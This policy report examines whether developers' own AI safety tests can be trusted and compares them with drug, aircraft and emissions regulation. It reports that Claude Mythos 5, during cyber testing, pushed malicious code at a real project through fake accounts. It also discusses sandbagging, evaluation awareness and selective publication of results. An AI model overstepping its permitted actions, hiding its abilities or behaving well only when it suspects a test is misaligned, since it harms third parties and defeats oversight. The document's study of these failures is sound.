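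OpenAI's figure overstated the released model's abilities, which in a safety test would be an error on the side of caution. An error is more worrying when a later version can do something the tested one could not. About a month after Mythos Preview's launch, AISI tested a newer version under the same name. It finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on the 32-step attack could be luck. But a statement that Mythos Preview could not complete the second simulation would have been out of date within weeks.

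### Choosing what to publish

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few favoured companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most.

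In the study's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead that size means winning about 64% of direct comparisons. The researchers also entered models on the real site and found that submitting several could give an advantage even when the models were identical, because each score depends partly on luck and a company can pick its highest.

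The same thing could happen with a danger test. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 10% of attempts, and the developer runs ten batches of 20 attempts. Each batch has a 12% chance of containing no dangerous answers (0.9²⁰), so there is a 73% chance that at least one batch contains none. The developer could then publish only that batch and report no dangerous answers, even though it had seen about 20 in total. A team can do much the same thing without intending to mislead, by repeatedly adjusting its test until the results look sensible. The EU's Code of Practice deals with this by requiring all relevant results, but an outsider who sees only a published summary cannot tell how many batches there were.

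### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests. An AI model can recognise tests without being programmed to, because it can learn from its training data what they tend to look like. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

The simplest way to measure how often models recognise that they are being tested is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reported that the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. This method gives a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that do not write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time.

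Another method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. Li and colleagues report that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools.

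Li and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. The 0.89 is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.83 because the transcripts were different.

Li and colleagues also found that weak elicitation affects the measurement of awareness. Needham's team had asked every model the same five questions, chosen because they worked well on one model. When Li's team chose the best questions for each model, scores rose by up to 0.08. A developer that used one fixed set could therefore underestimate its model's awareness.

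The third approach is to look for signs of suspicion in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card, reports that Anthropic used this method and found that Mythos Preview seemed to consider that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Several research teams, including one at Anthropic, have altered the internal signals linked to test awareness and seen safety-related behaviour change. This is better evidence that awareness affects behaviour than a high AUROC, which shows only that a model can recognise a test.

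### Failing on purpose

A model that recognises a test might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In the virus test, a deliberate wrong answer would look like an honest mistake, and repeating the question would not help if the model kept giving wrong answers on purpose.

AISI published an "auditing game" in December 2025 that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging. One team trained some models to underperform, and another tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Further training on correct answers brought out the hidden ability, but it also improved some models that had not been sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been. This uncertainty may not matter much for a safety test, since the developer mainly needs to know what the model could do after further training.

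Researchers had taught those models to underperform, so the exercise does not show how often ordinary models sandbag. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but lists as limitations that they may have more than the company believes and that they may recognize when they are being tested without the company noticing.

### The July 2026 incident

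In July 2026, AISI was testing how well several models could attack simulated computer networks. It had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 failed to solve one challenge by the permitted methods and turned to a real, unrelated software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the person who maintains the project to accept the code. The maintainer never did, and AISI found no real harm.

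XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI found 19 forbidden actions in 10 of its 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine affected runs out of the model's 43. In some challenges, AISI's instructions mistakenly barred the model from using the network it needed for the intended solution.

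Anthropic had written in its system card that Mythos 5's behaviour in tests was roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. AISI's follow-up work gave a very different impression. It built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give these results:

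| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Forbidden or harmful |
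| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Forbidden or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% may be too low. Anthropic's comparison covered many kinds of behaviour and could be fair as an average. But a regulator who relied on it would not have known that the two models might differ so much in this behaviour.

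AISI also replayed the original incident without internet access. Each replay began just before the model submitted the malicious code, with a summary of its work up to that point. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person and had no part in the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay. But when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. A developer that tested the model only by asking it questions would have received reassuring answers.

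GPT-5.5 made no attacks in 500 runs, but this is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. By the 3/n rule, that result would put its attack rate below 0.6% if the runs were independent, but they were not, because AISI ran each of the 100 scenarios five times. The same model also frequently continued attacks in replays that began with one already under way, although preparing for an attack counted as continuing. In the 100 scenarios, it held back mainly because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack more often where attacking was easier.

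### Did the newer models improve?

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also mentioned much more often that AISI might be testing their conduct. Mythos 5 mentioned this in only 2% of its runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test.

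The rate that testers observe is an average of how the model behaves when it suspects a test and how it behaves when it doesn't. If *s* is the share of runs in which it suspects a test, then:

observed attack rate = *s* × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − *s*) × (rate when unsuspecting)

Suppose a new model attacks in 60% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test, and never attacks when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of runs, testers will see attacks in only 6% (0.1 × 60%). That is a tenth of Mythos 5's rate, although the new model is just as dangerous when it doesn't suspect a test.

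By the same calculation, awareness of the test could explain the whole fall from 60% to 0.3% only if Mythos 5.1 recognised the test in 99.5% of runs. That is possible, because a model's output doesn't always show that it has recognised a test, but it is a strong assumption.

Other results suggest that the improvement is real but smaller than the table implies. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's own simulations, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 also frequently continued the attack in AISI's replays. A developer could truthfully quote 0.3% or 30% for the same model, depending on which simulation it used.

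A model that suspects a test may behave well because it thinks its conduct is being graded, or it may attack because it thinks everyone around it is simulated and no one will be harmed. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses from its software tools were fake. Its 32% attack rate might therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet, although AISI points out that the attacks broke the model's instructions in either case.

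Mythos 5 had wrongly reasoned during the real incident that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model describes the test as fake. A regulator should be more careful with good behaviour, because the developer has an interest in presenting it as proof of safety.

### Unfavourable findings and better tests

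Developers do publish results that make them look bad. Most of the evidence against Mythos Preview's test scores comes from Anthropic's own system card. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also admits errors in how the company trained, monitored and evaluated that model. The Post Office's managers, by contrast, avoided an independent review of Horizon because they would have had to disclose it.

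A company that discloses its mistakes can still miss some. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. In August, while preparing records for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic staff found a fourth case in a set of transcripts the company had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It found no other cases as serious. Anthropic might not have made this far more thorough search if it had not been preparing to show its records to someone else.

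Many of the ordinary errors have known remedies. Testers can give the model more attempts and more computing power, keep their questions private, read the transcripts, and repeat important tests on the version they release. These measures take time and money, and they make mistakes less likely but don't rule them out.

Evaluation awareness is harder to fix. UK AISI built a test that imitated the work of a coding assistant inside an AI company, and Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that four models from 2025 could not reliably tell its transcripts from real ones. But newer models that AISI tested in April 2026 could reliably tell the difference when asked. None of them began sabotaging the research they were supposed to help with. When AISI placed them in the middle of sabotage, Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never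 did. AISI advised caution about these results, partly because the models were increasingly aware of being tested.

A promising alternative is to suppress the model's internal signals that it is being tested, and compare its behaviour in the same scenario with and without them. If the model behaves worse when the signals are suppressed, its good behaviour depended at least partly on recognising the test. But testers need access to the model's internal workings, and they cannot be sure that they have suppressed every signal or left everything else unchanged.

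Developers can also check their test results against records of real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. Even then, models sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model doing real work inside the company appeared to think it was in a simulation. At that rate, it would happen in about 7,600 of every million tasks.

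## Who can check a developer's results, and what are they allowed to see?

Nonprofits, consultancies and government institutes check developers' safety tests, but they usually see only what the developer agrees to show them. Some began to see much more in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let external evaluators work inside their offices. Outside checks have found weak arguments and a miscounted answer in one developer's safety report. Developers can still keep much of the evidence out of the published findings, so the public must trust the evaluator's judgement instead of the developer's.

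### What each kind of access reveals

An evaluator with access only to the public product can ask it the same questions as any customer. In the virus example, where the developer's testers gave up when the model refused, this evaluator would get refusals too. The evaluator could prove the developer wrong by finding a wording that got past the refusals, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence that the developer was right.

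Testing a version without safeguards would probably have exposed the mistake quickly. Developers call a model "helpful-only" if they have trained it to answer any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes letting biology and cybersecurity evaluators test models both with and without safeguards. Comparing the results helps show whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it.

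OpenAI also let several organisations read the model's reasoning. Reading it can reveal that a model recognised a test, cheated or failed on purpose, any of which might look like an honest result to someone who sees only the answers. However, the reasoning includes only what the model wrote down.

Evaluators with access to the weights can train the model further to see whether a hidden ability emerges, or suppress the internal signals that indicate it is being tested. They can also compare hash values to confirm that the developer released the same version it tested. They can do all of this on the developer's computers, without having their own copy of the weights.

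Training records can show whether test questions leaked into the training data, or whether training rewarded bad behaviour. Test logs can show whether the developer ran ten batches of a test and published only the best one. In the virus example, a few dozen transcripts might be enough to show that the testers stopped at the first refusal.

Staff can describe things that nobody wrote down, such as a test the company abandoned or an argument over how to score an answer. An evaluator who can talk to the engineers is also more likely to find out which records to ask for than the sub-postmasters were.

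Outsiders can't always repeat a test, even with good access. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI trained a version to be dangerous, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do. Few organisations outside the major developers could have done the same, so OpenAI asked evaluators to review its methods and results. It changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. Reviewers can catch a badly designed test this way, but they will probably miss a wrongly recorded result unless they see the raw data.

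### From approval to redaction

Developers have often had the power to stop evaluators from publishing. Contract extracts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required evaluators to submit their research for written approval and treated everything an unreleased model produced as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the extracts did not limit its review to those grounds.

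METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, obtained better terms for a pilot in February and March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' reasoning, and none could veto the public report. But a company could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone until it had approved the use of its private information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also allowed redactions, and mentioned them only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

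Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require the team to redact certain sensitive information.

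OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access too. The arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, are narrower, and researchers told NPR that they fell far short of the promise (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). They cover four organisations:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
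- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives it six weeks from early December.
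- Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work for OpenAI. The comparison seems fair. The work could make the models safer, but it is a weaker check on what OpenAI tells the public.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What they can publish |
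|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contracts | Early versions of models; sometimes versions without safeguards, or the models' reasoning | Research that OpenAI has approved in writing |
| METR's pilot at four companies | The best internal models, their reasoning and information about their use | Its own report, without any private information that a company withholds |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access | Its own reports, subject to redactions |
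| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and staff | Two reports, subject to redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's written safety arguments | Findings about released models only, subject to redactions |

The conditions on interviews and unreleased models could matter as much as the redactions. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

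Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. Models can do harm before release, as an OpenAI agent did when it broke into Hugging Face. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but outsiders won't see them.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense if criminals could use the published finding to get around a safeguard. It is harder to justify if the evaluators found that a test was too easy, because regulators may already be relying on that test's result.

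### Government institutes

Government institutes often need a developer's cooperation, even though they don't need its money. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the British and American institutes and with private evaluators. It also said that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release. Testing the final candidates reduces the risk that the results apply only to a version that is never released.

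The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain's AI Security Institute both test models under voluntary agreements. The British institute has published findings about Mythos 5, but it cannot insist on seeing the next model, and eWeek has reported that Anthropic kept its latest Claude model out of the institute's pre-release testing. In the EU, the AI Office can demand access by law.

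Rival developers have the expertise and computing power to test each other's models, and OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025. In its account of the exercise, quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic said no single research team could explore all the useful ideas for tests. A competitor might find problems that a friendly evaluator would miss, though it has a commercial reason to exaggerate them.

### What outside checks have found

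In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could take over the work completely.

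METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. So the conclusion seems to have been right for that model, but a regulator who accepted the same argument for a more capable model could have made a serious mistake.

The next disagreement depended on access to a private document. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two"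 would have been more informative.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public version of the report left out Anthropic's doubt about which side of the threshold it was on, so nobody reading it could have known about that doubt. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

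METR also made its own estimate, which was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main benchmark gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the result to 1.4. An outside check can therefore leave considerable doubt even when the evaluators have unusually good access.

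Other reviews have relied more on the developer's account. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Reviewers in that position can check whether the argument follows from the evidence, but they have to take the evidence largely on trust.

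### Why developers hold things back

Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are reasonable. A detailed account of how testers got a model to design a virus could help someone else do the same, and a developer that expects its rivals to read its training methods has a reason to refuse evaluators any access.

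But secrecy can also remove most of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details might help rival companies speed up their own work. That is a stronger reason than an ordinary trade-secret claim, because the report was about what makes AI research faster, and publishing the details could have spread the speed-up.

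METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. However, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Giving the full version to a second evaluator or a regulator would let them check METR's judgement without revealing the evidence to competitors.

Evaluators can also be security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near misses. The incidents are a good reason to make evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment, but a much weaker reason to refuse them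 access.

### Time and staff

Evaluators sometimes get too little time to find a model's limits. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR raised this concern about its 2025 work on o3 and o4-mini. METR expected that more effort to draw out the models' abilities would have produced higher scores. The virus example involves the same kind of underestimate.

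Longer visits let evaluators read more, but not everything. METR's work at Anthropic between August and October 2026 took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week. Reading one transcript a minute for all of that time would have covered about 66,000, or 0.7% of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic examined in its search for break-ins. Evaluators therefore need AI to do much of the reading, and the developer often supplies it. Anthropic gave METR free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

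### How independent the evaluators are

METR took no payment from Anthropic for that assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, although both developers cover computing costs. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the results. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. With that much at stake, Accenture has an obvious reason to keep Anthropic as a client, even if no single payment depends on a favourable finding.

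An evaluator that refuses payment still needs developers' goodwill. After its four-company pilot, METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with developers, and that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out such claims is ordinary editing, but METR deserves credit for admitting that those relationships influenced its decisions.

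Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, flatly concludes that it is not, citing METR's small staff, its social ties to AI companies' employees (which METR has acknowledged) and Anthropic's power to end the arrangement. This goes too far, because METR has since publicly disputed parts of Anthropic's risk report. But those disputes did not threaten a major release, and nobody knows what either side would do if one did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic could withdraw METR's access, while a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

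### Standards for reports and audits

Anthropic said in its announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Standards do exist for some narrower questions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, with a three-page template for developers. Under STREAM, developers report how the testers built and scored a test, how they tried to draw out the model's abilities and how the results affected the developer's conclusions. A developer that reported these honestly would have revealed the flaw in the virus test, but a reporting standard cannot show whether a report is honest.

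Transluce will use another standard, AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, to document the conditions it worked under. If an evaluator finds nothing, readers should then be able to tell whether it searched thoroughly or the developer refused its requests.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors use confidential information to examine a company's safety and security practices, beyond individual tests. It defines four levels of assurance, from audits over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Stating the level would stop a developer from presenting a brief review as a full audit. The current pilots are far from the highest level, since the developer still controls much of the access.

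Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for auditing. Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with established rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra worries that researchers won't be able to develop one if the evidence stays private. This is a good reason to publish as much of the evidence as possible, but auditors can catch some errors, such as a miscounted survey, without a complete science of AI risk.

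## How do other regulators treat companies' tests of their own products?

Regulators of medicines, aircraft and cars have relied for decades on tests that companies run on their own products. The results have been most trustworthy where companies had to settle the test's design in advance and outsiders could redo the analysis or measure the product in ordinary use. Product liability law deals with the same problem after somebody has been hurt. For products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, courts in EU countries are to presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. English criminal courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working correctly.

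### Medicines

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States pays for the trials and sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it, so gaps in the evidence count against the company. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the FDA can refuse to approve a drug simply because there is too little information to tell whether it is safe.

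The company must also supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (1972) quoted the statutory definition, which requires adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. The company complained that the FDA had rejected five of its studies. The main issue was whether the FDA had adequate support for finding the evidence insufficient. The FDA did not have to prove that the drug was useless.

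A patient may recover without treatment, or because of a placebo effect, and a hopeful doctor may see an improvement that isn't there. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that a well-controlled trial guards against these errors with a clear protocol, a comparison group, and ways of choosing and assigning patients that limit bias. The FDA also wants companies to discuss their plans with it before the main trial, so it can object to a weak design before they spend money on it.

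Since 2007, US law has required companies to register most drug trials on a public website within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Leading medical journals expect registration before enrolment. Each entry states what the trial will measure. If a company ran ten trials and published only the best, anyone could see the other nine entries and ask about them, whereas extra batches of an AI safety test may leave no public record.

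The U.S. Code's *New drugs* requires applicants to submit "full reports of investigations" into a drug's safety and effectiveness. FDA statisticians can reanalyse the data on individual patients, and inspectors can compare those data with the original records at hospitals and laboratories. The FDA introduced its laboratory rules after finding in the 1970s that a large testing company, Industrial Bio-Test, had fabricated results from animal studies. The rules require laboratories to keep their raw data and have a quality unit separate from the scientists running the study.

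A regulator can inspect a company's tests and still make a bad decision. In 2002, FDA inspectors found serious problems at the site that had enrolled the most patients in a large safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek. The doctor who ran that site later went to prison for fraud. The FDA still approved Ketek in 2004, saying that it had relied on other evidence. It sharply restricted the drug's use in 2007 after reports of liver failure.

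The FDA is reducing the evidence it expects. It traditionally wanted two convincing trials, but in February 2026 the heads of the agency and of its biologics centre announced that the default would be one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, acknowledge that a second trial lowers the risk of a false positive. A single trial of a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring it. The chance that two independent trials would both do so is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000.

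How much this matters depends on how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and a trial correctly detects a working drug 90% of the time. If each drug had to pass one trial, 90 useful drugs and about 22 useless ones would pass, so a fifth of the drugs that passed would be useless. If each drug had to pass two trials, fewer than one useless drug would pass on average, but only 81 useful ones would. These figures are invented and don't include the effect of the confirmatory evidence, which could rule out some of the 22 useless drugs.

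Prasad and Makary reply that two badly designed trials can mislead as easily as one, and that reviewers can examine a single trial more closely. They estimate that one pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million, and say that bringing a drug to market easily takes more than seven years on average. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. The legal standard has not changed, but Arnold & Porter think the draft guidance that followed in June could leave the FDA having to justify asking for a second trial. That would shift the burden of proof in practice.

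### Aircraft

Boeing tests its own aircraft and must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that each design meets the safety rules. The FAA also lets some Boeing employees do part of the checking on its behalf. They can approve test plans and certify that a component complies. Boeing still pays these employees and decides their promotions. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, and Boeing's engineers usually know the aircraft better.

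The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated it on two flights, and the pilots could not regain control. The crashes killed 346 people, WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane* reports.

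Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to such a malfunction within about four seconds. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not give the FAA this result. Some employees who knew about it had authority to act for the FAA, but they did not report it either.

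During development, Boeing also made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. Two of its technical pilots concealed the extension from the FAA group that decided what training airline pilots needed, and the group left MCAS out of its report. Airline pilots therefore flew the aircraft without knowing the software existed.

Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors that the two technical pilots had deceived the FAA group. The finding that Boeing withheld information therefore does not rest on the committee's report alone, which Republicans on the committee called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

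It is less clear how far delegation was to blame. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" as one of the committee's five main factors, alongside production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment and Boeing's influence over its regulator. A separate panel appointed by the US transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective overall, and commercial flying had become extremely safe under it. FAA engineers could also have accepted the four-second assumption if nobody had shown them the simulator result. But an engineer employed by the FAA who knew of that result would have had much less reason to withhold it.

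In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which still lets the FAA delegate approvals to manufacturers' employees. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates the approval of a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA also approves the employees who act for it and can penalise supervisors who interfere with their work.

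These changes address specific failures in the MAX's certification, but the employees still work for the manufacturer. In 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against these employees, because managers could still influence their pay. By comparison, Anthropic does not employ METR's evaluators.

The MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months while Boeing redesigned the software and the FAA reviewed it. Boeing could have reported the ten-second simulator result in 2012 with almost no effort, but acting on it might have meant changing the design or training pilots, which Boeing wanted to avoid.

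### Cars

Carmakers also run most of their own emissions tests. In the standard test, a car sits on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. It turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was already checking manufacturers' results. ICCT (2015), a white paper by the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, says American regulators repeated tests on about 15% of vehicles, published the results and arranged further tests after cars had been sold. European regulators did no confirmatory testing, and their results were not public. But repeating the laboratory test could not expose Volkswagen, because the company's software recognised the test no matter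 who ran it.

A small outside study in normal driving did expose the problem. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) and their colleagues at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them around California. They drove one nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. One Volkswagen produced 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

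Both Volkswagens met the limit in California's official laboratory. The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within it on the road, so the equipment and routes were unlikely to explain the gap between the Volkswagens' laboratory and road results. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that the project received about $69,387 in funding. The ICCT's *Real-world versus type-approval NOx and CO2 emissions from diesel cars in Europe* (2017) later put the number of American Volkswagens with the illegal software at 590,000, so the funding came to about 12 cents per affected car.

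The researchers had found a discrepancy but didn't know its cause, and they had no power to make Volkswagen explain it. For more than a year, Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults were responsible, and recalled cars for a software update that barely helped. It admitted in September 2015 that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

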